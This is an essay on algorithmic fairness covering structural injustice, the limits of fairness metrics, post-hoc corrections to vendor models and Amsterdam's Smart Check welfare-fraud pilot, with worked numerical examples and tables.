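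The coin scores are calibrated, and Hedden gives a separate reason for keeping calibration as a criterion. If a score of 0.7 meant a 70% risk for one group and a 50% risk for another, the same score would be different evidence depending on a person's group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports Hu's objection that everyone belongs to many groups, so a score that means the same for Black and white defendants may still mean different things for younger and older ones. Only perfect prediction would make a score mean the same for every possible group, so calibration for one pair of groups achieves less than Hedden suggests.

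Another difficulty is that the chances of Hedden's labelled coins are known exactly, so nobody could have predicted the flips better. A risk score for people is only an estimate, and its developer may have put less effort into getting it right for some groups. On Lazar and Stone's view, a model that predicts less well for a disadvantaged group is unfair if its developer could improve those predictions without making predictions for other groups unreasonably worse. Hedden's example does not refute this view, because no one could improve the coin algorithm, but it does show that a gap in error rates is not enough to establish unfairness.

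Babic and Johnson King instead look for signs that the people behind an algorithm care equally about each group. They compare the ratio of false positives to false negatives, since a system that makes many false accusations against one group in order to miss few offenders may have been built with too little regard for that group's interests. Hellman similarly argues that a difference in this ratio is not itself unfair but is a reason to suspect unfairness. The original welfare model passes this test, with one false positive for every false negative in each group, even though its false positive rates are 20% and 5%. COMPAS fails because its ratio of false accusations to misses was higher for Black defendants. The ratio distinguishes two cases that look alike when we compare only false positive rates, though a suspicious ratio would still need an explanation.

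All of these positions assess the decision itself. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that this is the mistake, and that the impossibility arises because researchers frame the decision too narrowly. In the usual method, which he calls "formal algorithmic fairness", researchers check whether a procedure treats people alike, given how they differ when they reach it. A college that judges every applicant by the same test scores can meet this standard even if some applicants went to much worse schools. His alternative, "substantive algorithmic fairness", is to consider whether using an algorithm would reduce social hierarchy and oppression. He recommends reducing the inequalities that exist before a decision and the harm that follows from an unfavourable one.

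A formula from Chouldechova helps to show what the second of these reforms would change. If a flag always brings the same penalty, then among people who do not have the outcome:

difference in average penalty = penalty × difference in false positive rates

Suppose the welfare office stops payments for ten weeks whenever the model flags a claim. Correctly paid people then lose an average of two weeks of benefits in A and half a week in B. Most work on fairness metrics aims to shrink the difference in false positive rates. The office could instead keep paying people while it investigates, which would prevent these losses in both groups without changing the model. It could also look into why overpayments are more common in A. If the cause is a confusing form, a clearer one might bring the base rates closer together.

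Green describes such reforms as an escape from the impossibility. This is right as a matter of policy, because the reforms make the conflict between metrics matter less, and sometimes hardly at all. Mathematically, the metrics will still conflict as long as base rates differ and predictions are imperfect. A judge cannot improve the schools before a bail hearing, and a welfare office may have no power to change the penalty. Such institutions still have to decide which metric to favour, as Amsterdam did for its welfare-fraud model.

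## What makes a problem structural, and whether data and metrics can reach it

Some critics of AI ethics think the most serious harms come from institutions and background inequality, and they call these harms structural. In their view, such harms call for changes to the institution that uses a model rather than to the model itself. A welfare office, for example, could make its benefits form clearer or its penalties milder. People also use "structural" loosely for any problem that is large and hard to fix, so this section starts with the theory behind the term.

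### A tenant nobody wrongs

The theory comes from the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whose *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) tells the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums, so she has to move. She can't afford the few flats near her job. She settles for a one-bedroom flat 45 minutes' drive away and spends her savings on the down payment for a car. Then she learns that the landlord, like most landlords, wants three months' rent as a deposit. The wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She and her children now face homelessness.

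Nobody in the story treats Sandy badly, and one letting agent goes out of his way to help her. Her trouble isn't bad luck either, because a city that leaves housing to the market will predictably have too few cheap flats. Young defines structural injustices as harms that come from "structural processes in which many people participate". She uses "structure" to mean the rules, habits, resources and physical surroundings, such as roads, within which people have to act. People keep the structure going through ordinary choices. For example, families move to the suburbs because they think life is better there, which brings in better schools and shops, drains some city neighbourhoods and helps to put the suburbs beyond Sandy's reach.

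To separate this from other problems, suppose that Sandy's new landlord screens applicants with a model.

| What goes wrong | Kind of problem | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| A bug makes the software read her monthly income as her annual income | Malfunction | Correct the code |
| The model learned from landlords who reported late rent more often when the tenant was a single mother | Biased data | Correct or replace the records |
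| The landlord turns away single mothers | Individual discrimination | Enforce the law against him |
| The model correctly predicts that she can't pay the deposit | Structural injustice | Build cheaper housing, limit deposits or run better buses |

An auditor who examined the model in the last row would find nothing wrong with it.

A causal story like Sandy's doesn't establish an injustice by itself. Someone could accept every step and still hold that landlords may ask for deposits and that society owes nobody a flat. Young acknowledges that people may contest her judgement that Sandy's situation is unjust, and assumes it for the rest of her lecture. Himmelreich and Lim, in *AI and Structural Injustice*, therefore divide the theory into two parts, and critics of an AI system need both: an explanation of how social structure produces an outcome, and a theory of justice to show why that outcome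 is wrong.

### Structural injustice in AI

Himmelreich and Lim apply the theory to the hospital software that predicted costs instead of illness. The mistaken label caused harm only because hospitals already spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients.

Himmelreich and Lim trace the likely reasons for that gap to social structure. Doctors may have absorbed stereotypes without noticing, and in many parts of the US white patients live closer to hospitals and clinics. Distrust of the medical system may also lead Black Americans to seek less care. Himmelreich and Lim cite evidence that too few Black Americans know of the Tuskegee study for it to be the direct cause of this distrust, though it is a popular explanation. They think reformers should concentrate on the causes that maintain a disadvantage rather than those that began it.

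*Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society* (Lin and Chen, 2022) follows medical AI from the choice of a problem to its use in hospitals. Developers need funding, and in the US cystic fibrosis, which mostly affects white people, receives 3.4 times as much research money per patient as sickle cell anaemia, a similarly severe disease that mostly affects Black people. Developers also need data, and most of the US medical data used to train algorithms come from California, Massachusetts and New York. One score for predicting whether a woman can give birth vaginally after a caesarean used race as an input and gave Black and Hispanic women lower chances. Once a system is in use, a rich hospital may use it to assist its doctors, while a poor hospital may rely on it because it has too few doctors.

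From this they conclude that AI bias is a form of structural injustice, and that it exists when AI systems interact with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. This definition covers cases that an audit of the model would miss, but it is very broad. A cancer detector that worked equally well for everyone would count as biased if only rich hospitals could buy it. The inequality would be real, but calling it bias could lead people to look for a fault in the software when the problem is the hospitals' budgets.

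### The argument, premise by premise

The critics' case against relying on data and metrics has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Some harms arise from institutions and background inequality.
2. Data and metrics describe only a model's inputs and outputs.
3. So changing the data or improving the metrics can leave the cause of a harm intact.

It is hard to deny that some harms have such causes, but people can reasonably dispute how much of a particular harm they explain. Himmelreich and Lim report that sceptics regard structural injustice as a set of conjectures without definite causal mechanisms. Researchers can address this objection by testing the mechanisms one at a time. If distance explains why hospitals spend less on Black patients, for example, the gap should shrink when researchers compare patients who live equally far from a clinic.

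*Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* (Selbst, boyd and colleagues, 2019) provides the main support for the claim about inputs and outputs. Programmers routinely use abstraction, which means treating a system as a box with inputs and outputs and ignoring everything around it. Selbst and colleagues argue that this is a mistake when the goal is fairness, because fairness is a property of institutions such as courts and employers, not of a tool on its own. They describe five traps that result from this use of abstraction.

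The framing trap is to leave out part of the system that produces the decision. Suppose a risk tool recommends detaining 30% of defendants in each of two groups before trial, which satisfies statistical parity. The judge follows every recommendation in group B but releases a third of the group A defendants whom the tool recommends detaining. The court then detains 20% of A and 30% of B, so its decisions violate statistical parity even though the tool's recommendations satisfy it.

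The portability trap is the mistake of moving a tool between settings as if they were alike. Programmers value reusable code, so some researchers have designed a "fair" wrapper to fit around any model, whether it predicts crime or loan defaults. But even two courts may differ too much for the same wrapper to suit both.

The formalism trap is the mistake of supposing that a formula can capture everything fairness means. Firing someone because of her race is illegal, but firing her for another reason may be legal, even though the outcome is the same. A metric that counts outcomes can't distinguish these cases. US employment law uses a number, the four-fifths rule, only to begin an inquiry. The employer can then argue that its test is related to the job, and the worker can argue that a less discriminatory test would work as well.

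The ripple effect trap is failing to consider how a new tool changes the behaviour of the people around it, and the solutionism trap is failing to consider that the best answer may not be technical.

These traps are good evidence about how researchers usually apply metrics, but they don't show that measurement has to stop at the model. Himmelreich and Lim describe automatic licence plate readers, which police might install along main roads where Black Americans are more likely to live. Suppose a reader wrongly matches one plate in 10,000 to a list of wanted cars, whoever owns the car. A driver who passes two readers a day can expect a false match about every 14 years, while one who passes 20 a day can expect one about every 16 months. The error rate per scan is the same for both, so an auditor who looked only at the software would miss the difference. Counting false matches per resident would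 reveal it. Selbst and colleagues themselves want designers to include people and institutions in what they analyse. The premise therefore holds for metrics applied to a model alone, but not for measurement in general.

The conclusion is only that changing data or metrics can leave a cause intact. The change may still be worthwhile. The better label for the hospital software, for example, would have given sicker patients more of the places without changing why hospitals spent less on Black patients. Himmelreich and Lim also argue that structural injustice accumulates from disadvantages that look small individually. If so, there is good reason to remove these disadvantages, including those that an engineer can remove quickly.

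Measurement can also expose a problem that it can't solve. *Roles for computing in social change* (Abebe, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) makes this case, and the hospital study is an example. By comparing patients' scores with how ill they were, the researchers found a fault in the software and documented a gap in care that would have existed without it.

### Measuring the surroundings

A more ambitious reply is to measure structural injustice itself. In the position paper *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (2026, first released in August 2025), Tang, London and colleagues argue that researchers compare people by race or sex too often and by circumstances too rarely. They define a social determinant by three conditions. It describes a setting that many people share, such as a neighbourhood or school. It varies from place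 to place largely because of social forces such as public investment. If it is an average over the people in an area, nobody drew the area's boundaries according to the trait being averaged.

Race doesn't meet the definition because it belongs to an individual. A postcode doesn't meet it either, because it is only a label, but school funding per pupil in that postcode does. The distinction matters in practice because a city can increase school funding, whereas it can't improve a postcode.

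Tang and colleagues show that comparisons by race and sex can hide large differences within groups. In Californian census data from 2023, the median income of African American women was $38,000 in the least deprived areas, $23,800 in the middle group and $18,800 in the most deprived. Part of this gap arises because the deprivation index they used takes account of local incomes. Their medical data don't have this problem. In a US health system with one screening guideline for all its regions, white women in poor areas had their first recorded breast cancer screening on average over three years later than white women in rich areas. An audit by race and sex would miss this difference because it would put all these women in one group.

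Tang and colleagues then simulated giving 10,000 screenings to women in the poor region. With that region's existing screening ages, 1,367 women had their first screening by the time cancer developed. With the rich region's earlier ages, 1,461 did, a gain of about 7%. But the simulation counts any screening before the cancer as a success and assumes that regular screenings follow, so earlier screening was bound to look better. They say the simulation doesn't support causal claims.

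Tang and colleagues also warn that a remedy based on race alone can create a new unfairness. For example, a college might reserve places for minority applicants, who come disproportionately from a poor region with weak schools. The minimum score might then fall to 75 for minority applicants and rise to 81 for everyone else. A majority applicant from the poor region would need a higher score than a minority applicant from the rich region, despite having gone to worse schools. Tang and colleagues add that this harm is easier to avoid when the regions are more unequal. That can't be true if the college uses one minimum score for each group. Under their assumptions, any quota above the minority's share of applicants would then produce the harm, because minority applicants come more often from the region with lower scores.

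Their main proposal, Social Determinant Parity, compares a model's predictions across levels of deprivation or access to services and tracks the gaps over time. This could show a lender that it refuses most applicants from places with poor transport, whatever their race. But the metric still compares outputs between groups, and a gap doesn't show what would close it. If predictions are worse where schools have less money, the cause might be the schools or the lack of jobs that keeps local tax revenue low. Finding out takes other evidence, such as the randomised housing experiment they cite, in which physical health improved when families could move. In Sandy's city, an analyst could measure the shortage by counting the cheap flats near bus routes, but the count wouldn't identify which planning rule or investment decision maintains it.

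Ferrara uses "structure" in a different sense, for any system in which people's outcomes depend on their connections or rankings, and extends fairness methods to such systems. For example, a route planner might give drivers excellent directions but ruin a street's shops by sending everyone another way. An engineer can measure that loss and spread the traffic more evenly. This widens the range of problems that metrics can address, but a network can be unequal without any history of injustice.

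### Evidence that would fail in a just world

Some evidence predicts well only because of injustice. *Evidence Without Injustice* (Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti, 2025) compares two systems for directing police patrols. One uses past crime records to forecast where crime will occur. The other uses cameras spread evenly across the city. When someone reports a violent crime, it searches nearby footage for suspects and sends officers to the area.

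Both systems send more patrols to minority neighbourhoods because recorded violent crime is higher there, so innocent residents face more stops and searches under either system. Yet many people find the forecasts more troubling. Loi and colleagues argue that error rates can't explain why. In their view, the difference between the systems would still seem to matter even if the police equalised the false positive rates by demanding stronger evidence before acting on a forecast.

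Their explanation is that the two kinds of evidence depend on injustice to different degrees. They propose a test with four steps:

1. Identify why the evidence predicts the outcome.
2. Decide whether that mechanism is part of a structural injustice.
3. If it is, imagine a similar world without the injustice, and ask whether the evidence would still predict the outcome.
4. If it would, the evidence passes; otherwise it fails.

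For the crime forecasts, they trace a chain from redlining (refusing mortgages in Black neighbourhoods) through segregation, underfunded schools and unemployment to concentrated poverty and crime. Without redlining and segregation, they argue, crime would be spread more evenly, and past crime in a neighbourhood would be a weak predictor of future crime there. The forecasts therefore fail the test, while a camera passes because it would record a robbery in a just city too.

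Some predictions pass the test, so it doesn't simply separate predictions from observations. Pickpockets work in busy stations because crowds are distracted, which would also be true in a just society, so a prediction based on past thefts at a station passes. So does one based on a run of burglaries on one block over several nights. A risk score based on a defendant's address or employment would probably fail.

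One objection is that nobody knows what a world without segregation would look like. Loi and colleagues reply that we need only reasonable confidence, and that some cases are easy. Witnesses would still recognise suspects in a just world, whereas a postcode would probably no longer predict who repays a loan. But many cases are matters of degree, and the test, which has only two verdicts, doesn't specify how much loss of predictive value is too much. Crime records for a whole city, for example, reflect stations and nightlife as well as the effects of segregation, so they would lose only some of their predictive value.

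Loi and colleagues would be more cautious about using evidence that fails the test to punish people, but they see an added reason to use it to help them. If unstable housing predicts that a drug will work badly because patients miss appointments, a hospital should offer transport or help with housing instead of denying them the drug. By contrast, if diabetes makes the drug less effective in the body, the evidence passes even when poverty contributed to the diabetes, because transport wouldn't make the drug work. A city could respond to the crime records with street lighting and mediation instead of patrols.

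Passing the test isn't enough for fairness either, as the hospital software shows. In a just world, equally ill patients would receive equal care, so medical costs would be a better guide to illness than they are now. Cost therefore passes the test even though it misleads in the actual world. An analyst has to check separately whether the evidence is accurate now, and ordinary metrics help with that.

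The test supports the critics on one important point, which is that nobody can apply it by looking at inputs and outputs alone. Two systems could send the same patrols to the same streets with the same error rates and still get different verdicts. But the test also gives people who work with data a definite question to investigate, and the answer may be to keep the data and change what the institution does with them.

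### Correcting a model you cannot open

An institution that buys its software may be able to adjust little except the outputs. *Fairness Theatre* (McConvey, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tested what such adjustments achieve with early-warning systems, which colleges use to predict which students won't finish their programmes so that advisers can contact them. Colleges usually buy these systems from vendors whose contracts generally forbid inspecting or changing the model.

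The team had 15 years of student records from a public college in Ontario. They couldn't experiment on the vendor's system, so they built a replica of the same general type and treated it as sealed. They used 168,550 records of students entering their first semester, about half to train the replica, a quarter to set up the corrections and the remaining 42,138 to test them. The six corrections all work after the model has made its predictions:

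- *GetFair* moves one cut-off for everyone, balancing accuracy against equal rates of flagging.
- *Decoupled classifiers* reinterpret the scores separately for each group.
- *Reject option* changes borderline predictions in favour of a group that it treats as deprived.
- *Modification with bias scores* (MBS) reverses predictions that seem most closely tied to group membership.
- *Bias mitigation* uses a second model to estimate how a prediction would change if the student belonged to another group, and replaces some predictions for the group it treats as disadvantaged.
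- *Group-balanced conformal prediction* (GBCP) gives each group its own cut-off so that the system flags about half of each.

The replica flagged 24.4% of domestic students but only 8.4% of international students. It also missed many who needed help. The table gives the results by residency, where "missed" means the share of students who didn't complete their programme and hadn't been flagged.

| Correction | Domestic flagged | International flagged | Domestic missed | International missed | Predictions changed |
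|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% | – |
| GetFair | 20.6% | 8.4% | 49.9% | 56.4% | 942 |
| Decoupled classifiers | 24.4% | 8.4% | 43.8% | 56.3% | 0 |
| Reject option | 28.7% | 7.9% | 38.4% | 58.2% | 1,141 |
| MBS | 24.4% | 8.8% | 43.8% | 55.1% | 76 |
| Bias mitigation | 24.4% | 4.4% | 43.8% | 77.3% | 706 |
| GBCP | 53.0% | 56.4% | 16.4% | 8.7% | 15,485 |

Reject option and bias mitigation widened the gap they were supposed to close. The team had programmed both methods to treat the smallest group as the disadvantaged one. International students were the smaller group, so the methods changed more of the predictions about them to "will succeed", although the model already predicted success for them more often. Under bias mitigation, the share of struggling international students whom the system missed rose from 56.3% to 77.3%.

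McConvey and colleagues then set both methods to favour whichever group the model flagged most. Bias mitigation had no effect. Reject option roughly halved the gap in flagging, from 16.1 percentage points to 8.6, but missed more struggling domestic students (49.9%).

The metrics don't settle whether a flag is good or bad for a student. These methods treat a prediction of success as the favourable result. A flag may insult a student who is managing well and waste an adviser's time. But it may be the only route to help for a student who is failing, and if a flag is seen as help, the international students were worse off from the start.

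The results for gender most clearly illustrate what McConvey and colleagues call "fairness theatre", a correction that improves the numbers on a dashboard while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. Before correction, the model correctly predicted success for 96.6% of the women who would succeed and 93.1% of such men. MBS nearly closed this gap, raising the figures to 99.8% and 99.5%, by predicting success for almost everyone. As a result, the share of struggling students whom the system missed rose from 56.1% to 83.7% among women and from 40.6% to 73.4% among men.

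No correction clearly helped students whose gender the college recorded as unknown, a category that combined non-binary students with those who had given no answer. The test data included only 42 of these students. The uncorrected model correctly predicted success for 66.7% of those who succeeded. GetFair, reject option and GBCP each raised this to 72.2%, or one more student out of 18. MBS raised it to 100%, but only by predicting success for most of the group, including two thirds of those who struggled.

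GBCP came closest to equal flagging and found far more of the struggling students than any other method. But it also flagged half of the international students who would have succeeded anyway, and over a third of the domestic ones. McConvey and colleagues estimate that a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students would have to contact about 100 students per adviser in the first weeks of term. They consider this unworkable, probably rightly, but it means the main obstacle to helping more of the struggling students is the number of advisers, which no choice of cut-off can change.

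The label obscures other causes, because the college counts a student as unsuccessful whether she fails her courses, runs out of money or transfers to another institution. These students need different kinds of help, or none. A college that buys a prediction of "success" can equalise the prediction's errors across groups without learning which of these problems its students have.

The study is strong evidence that a college can improve a fairness metric and leave struggling students worse off, but weaker evidence that vendors' control is to blame. The team adapted several of the published methods, and their versions introduced the assumption that small groups are disadvantaged. A college that could see the flags could have noticed the mistake by comparing flag rates by residency, without access to the model's internals. McConvey and colleagues also couldn't check how closely the replica's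 predictions matched the vendor's, and they didn't observe how advisers or students responded to the flags. Most importantly, they didn't compare these corrections with what a college could achieve if it chose the label, the data and the training method itself. MBS might do just as badly on a model that the college had built. Separating the effect of the contract from the limits of the methods would require studying an institution that controls its own model from the beginning.

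## Amsterdam's attempt to build a fair welfare-fraud model

Amsterdam started designing Smart Check (*Slimme Check* in Dutch) in 2019 to pick out welfare applications for its investigators to examine. The city chose the training data and the fairness metric itself, and it did most of what ethics guidelines recommend, including carrying out impact assessments and consulting people on welfare. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, later spent eight months testing the model with the city's help.

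### Earlier Dutch systems

The city had good reason to be careful. From 2013 to 2019, according to *AI Debris* (2026), the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag possibly fraudulent applications for childcare benefits. The authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by Lighthouse, *MIT Technology Review* and the newspaper *Trouw*. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. It is unclear how much the algorithm was to blame, because officials also chose whom to investigate in other ways.

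From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a model to rank every welfare recipient in the city, and referred about 1,000 people a year for investigation. The model's 315 inputs included fluency in Dutch and caseworkers' comments on people's appearance. By the city's own evaluation, it was only 50% better at finding fraud than picking people at random. Lighthouse Reports found that the model gave higher scores to women, parents and young people, but Lighthouse had no data on how often it was wrong about each group. Rotterdam's code included a script to check whether the model singled out particular groups, but the city confirmed that it had not used the script.

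### Building Smart Check

When someone in Amsterdam applied for welfare, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced. Payments might be delayed in the meantime. More than half of these investigations found nothing wrong. The city wanted Smart Check to make the caseworker's decision instead, so that fewer people would be investigated and a larger share of investigations would find a problem. The city projected savings of €2.4 million a year.

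The developers chose an explainable boosting machine, a model that adds up a separate contribution from each input (and sometimes from pairs of inputs), so that staff can see what raised or lowered a score. It used 15 features, such as the applicant's assets, previous benefits and number of registered addresses. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity indirectly. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56.

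The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy", a term the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. Over half of these cases were labelled investigation-worthy, whereas caseworkers flagged only around 7% of people. Applicants nobody had suspected were therefore largely missing from the data, and the model could learn any prejudice in the caseworkers' choices.

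The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, a committee of up to 15 welfare recipients and advocates, opposed it. After several meetings, the council wrote in March 2022 that the experiment "affects the fundamental rights of citizens and should be discontinued". It considered the model disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The developers removed age and some other variables in response, but the city continued the project.

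### The first model's errors

Lighthouse published these results for the first model, by nationality:

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 53.04% | 34.58% |
| False positive rate (wrong flags among people who should not be flagged) | 43.88% | 25.86% |
| False discovery rate (wrong flags among all flags) | 33.33% | 39.60% |
| False positive share (wrong flags among the whole group) | 17.68% | 13.70% |

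Three of these measures suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The false discovery rate suggests bias against Dutch applicants, because a flag on a Dutch applicant was more likely to be a mistake.

The city chose to equalise the false positive share across groups. Its officials reasoned that needless investigations do harm, so each group should bear an equal burden. They rejected the false discovery rate because they saw it as a measure of how efficiently the model predicts, with little bearing on its overall effect on vulnerable groups.

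This is a sensible reason for counting wrongful investigations, but wrongly flagging an equal share of each group does not give each blameless person an equal risk. The figures in the table imply that about 60% of the non-Dutch applicants and 47% of the Dutch ones deserved investigation. If the model wrongly flagged 14% of each group, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would have a 35% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a blameless Dutch applicant, because a smaller share of the non-Dutch group was blameless. Rates of 47% and 60% also suggest that these data, like the training data, contained far more suspect cases than the city's ordinary caseload.

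The city also ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and had experts recheck the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Unusually, the city also tested its caseworkers, whose errors fell more often on women and Dutch nationals.

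To correct the model, the developers reweighted the training data by nationality, giving less weight to non-Western applicants whose files had deserved investigation and more to those whose files had not. Afterward, Western and non-Western applicants had almost equal false positive shares on the same test. The team did not try to correct the gap between men and women. Internal tests suggested the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers, and the city decided to try it on real applicants.

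### The pilot

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the reweighted model, this time with real consequences for applicants. According to Lighthouse, the model flagged more people than the caseworkers had, and its flags were hardly more likely to be right than theirs. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones.

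Lighthouse attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low, which is to be expected given the training data. In data where half the cases deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 means that an applicant's details raise the odds by a factor of about 1.27 (0.56/0.44). If only 7% of ordinary applicants deserve investigation, the same details raise an applicant's chance from 7% to about 9%. A threshold set as if that chance were 56% will flag far too many people. The city could have raised the threshold or trained the model on a random sample of applications.

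The reversal is harder to explain, and part of it may be chance. Suppose the pilot covered 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women, a difference of about 22%. A gap at least that large would occur about 15% of the time even if the model treated men and women alike. These numbers are invented, and the real ones may have been stronger evidence of a difference. But a sample of 1,600 is small for detecting modest differences between groups, and showing that there are none would take an even larger one. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, said the city could not "definitely" say that the model was not discriminating.

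Accounts of the pilot also conflict. Openresearch.amsterdam, the city's research platform, reports that in the final evaluation the model appeared to work better than the old method, with fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive. Lighthouse's account is more detailed and its calculations are public, but data protection law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so city staff ran Lighthouse's tests and returned only totals. The staff could not reproduce their original split between training and test data, and their figures for the reweighted model differed from those in the city's own bias report by more than rounding. Lighthouse saw no sign of manipulation and considers the results substantively the same, so the broad pattern is more reliable than the exact percentages.

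There was no proper comparison group either. Lighthouse says the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, while the Pulitzer Center says a person also reviewed each application. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register describes employees checking the applications that the model had flagged. Such checks would reveal wrong flags, but not which applications a caseworker would have picked without the model. Comparisons with caseworkers therefore seem to rely on their earlier record with different applicants.

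The sources give different dates for the pilot. Lighthouse dates it from June to August 2023, the register from April to July, and Openresearch.amsterdam from April to August. Most date the decision to stop to November 2023, when Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, announced it to the city council. However, Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the shelving to the autumn of 2024.

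### Did fixing one bias have to worsen another?

Reweighting had side effects even before the pilot. It brought the false positive shares of Dutch and non-Dutch applicants closer together but substantially widened the gap between their false discovery rates. Full-time parents already had a higher false positive rate than other applicants, and reweighting widened that gap too. The city had not checked how the model treated parents.

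When groups differ in how often they deserve investigation, the impossibility theorems rule out perfect equality on every metric at once, but they still allow improvement on every metric. Lighthouse is therefore wrong to claim that reducing bias on one definition is mathematically certain to increase it on another.

The city's own numbers provide a counterexample. Suppose a new model flags 40% of each group, and 35% of the flags in each group are wrong. The false positive share is the flag rate multiplied by the false discovery rate, so it is 14% in both groups. Three of the four gaps in the table disappear, and the fourth, in false positive rates, falls from 18 percentage points to about 8. Only this remaining gap is unavoidable as long as the other measures stay equal and the groups differ in how often their members deserve investigation.

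Amsterdam might not have been able to build such a model, and this one would miss more of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation. The trade-offs Lighthouse measured were real, but they resulted from this particular model and correction. The theorems cannot explain the pilot's failure either. The city had picked one fairness metric, which a model can satisfy whatever the base rates are, and the model still did not satisfy it.

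### Repair it, debate it or never build it

De Koning and others on the team thought they could fix Smart Check, and wanted about another year to test and refine it. The threshold was a plain mistake with a known remedy, but they couldn't be confident of fixing the reversal without knowing its cause. Another year of live tests would also have put more people through needless investigations. In a fairer trial, caseworkers and the model would have screened the same applications independently. Reviewers would have assessed the flagged applications without knowing whether a caseworker or the model had flagged them, along with a random sample of applications that neither had flagged.

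Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, thought the technical process had obscured political questions, such as what kinds of profiling are justified and what counts as bias. The choice of metric supports her view. The first model was unfair to non-Dutch applicants under one definition and to Dutch applicants under another, so someone had to decide which mistakes mattered more. Officials decided, and the elected council learned of the project only in March 2023, after years of development. But a council vote on the metric would not have corrected the threshold or made the model's results more stable.

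Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised Amsterdam, believed the city should never have used such a model on welfare applicants. He warned before the pilot that reweighting by nationality could leave hard-to-detect bias against smaller groups, such as migrant women. In November 2023 he recommended stopping, arguing that the model inevitably risked automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown it to be useful enough to justify this risk. He also questioned whether a government may use data on people's past behaviour to judge what they will do. Amnesty International holds a similar view and in June 2026 called for a ban on risk-profiling algorithms in government (van Trigt, 2026, *Amnesty International*).

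The pilot supports de Zwart's argument about usefulness, since the city spent roughly €500,000 and got little from it. His objection to judging people by past data would apply equally to a model that worked. But he would need to explain why caseworkers should be allowed to make similar judgements. When the city dropped Smart Check, it went back to a process it had analysed and found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, called this "a bit like no decision".

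Existing enforcement elsewhere in the Netherlands is not neutral either. *Minister seeks inquiry into benefit fines for non-Dutch surnames* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes an internal analysis at the UWV, a national benefits agency, which found that the agency's fraud unit fined people with non-Dutch surnames more often and more harshly. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council accepted that Amsterdam's old process was discriminatory too. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with burdensome paperwork, officials' distrust of people on welfare, and benefits that lagged behind the cost of living. De Zwart suggested that the city build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. Such a model would still make mistakes, but the people it flagged would be offered money instead of being investigated.

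The evidence best supports a narrower conclusion, that this version of Smart Check was not ready to use. The city found this out because it tested the model on real applications and had said in advance what would count as failure. It then stopped after a few months, while Rotterdam used its model for about four years. That is a success for measurement, even though the model failed. The city has been slower to examine its caseworkers. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process, but by June 2025 it had postponed publication several times.

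## Whether ethics measurements and bias audits capture harm

Amsterdam judged Smart Check largely by how many people it wrongly flagged. One wrong flag might make an applicant spend an hour looking for bank statements, while another might lead to a home visit from investigators and delay the applicant's rent money. The city's metric counted each as one mistake. An institution can therefore know how often its system goes wrong without knowing how much harm the mistakes do. Researchers have proposed hundreds of ethics measures with the same limitation, and New York City requires one of them by law.

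### Concepts and their measurements

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) borrows the social sciences' distinction between a construct and its operationalisation. A construct is an idea that nobody can observe directly, such as poverty, good teaching or fairness. Its operationalisation is the procedure for measuring it. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting measurement captures the idea. Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements agree, so a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy is reliable even though its readings are wrong.

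Treating a measurement as if it were the thing it is meant to measure can hurt people even when every record is accurate. Britain's Universal Credit system measured a claimant's income over monthly periods that started from the date the person applied. Human Rights Watch reported that if an employer paid someone £1,000 on 30 March and again on 29 April, the system could count both payments in the same period. It would then treat the person as earning £2,000 a month and withhold benefits. The payment records were accurate, but the calculation relied on the false assumption that a month's deposits are always a month's wages.

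Fairness metrics rest on assumptions of this kind too. Suppose a company uses software to decide which job applicants to interview, and checks it for statistical parity by comparing the shares of men and women whom the software advances. The construct is whether men and women have a fair chance at the job, and the gap between the two shares is its operationalisation. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven parts. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), which applies their framework to language models that grade other models' answers, gives short definitions of the parts. Four of them suggest checks the company could run:

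| Type of validity | What it requires | A check on the hiring metric |
|---|---|---|
| Content | The measure covers all relevant aspects of the idea | Ask whether it reflects who saw the advert, who was qualified and what happened at interview |
| Convergent | It agrees with other measures of the same idea | Send in pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's sex, and compare the replies |
| Predictive | It predicts related things that people can observe | See whether departments with larger gaps go on to hire fewer equally experienced women |
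| Hypothesis | It supports what people already know about the idea | Drop a pointless requirement that excludes women, such as a minimum height for a desk job, and see whether the gap shrinks |

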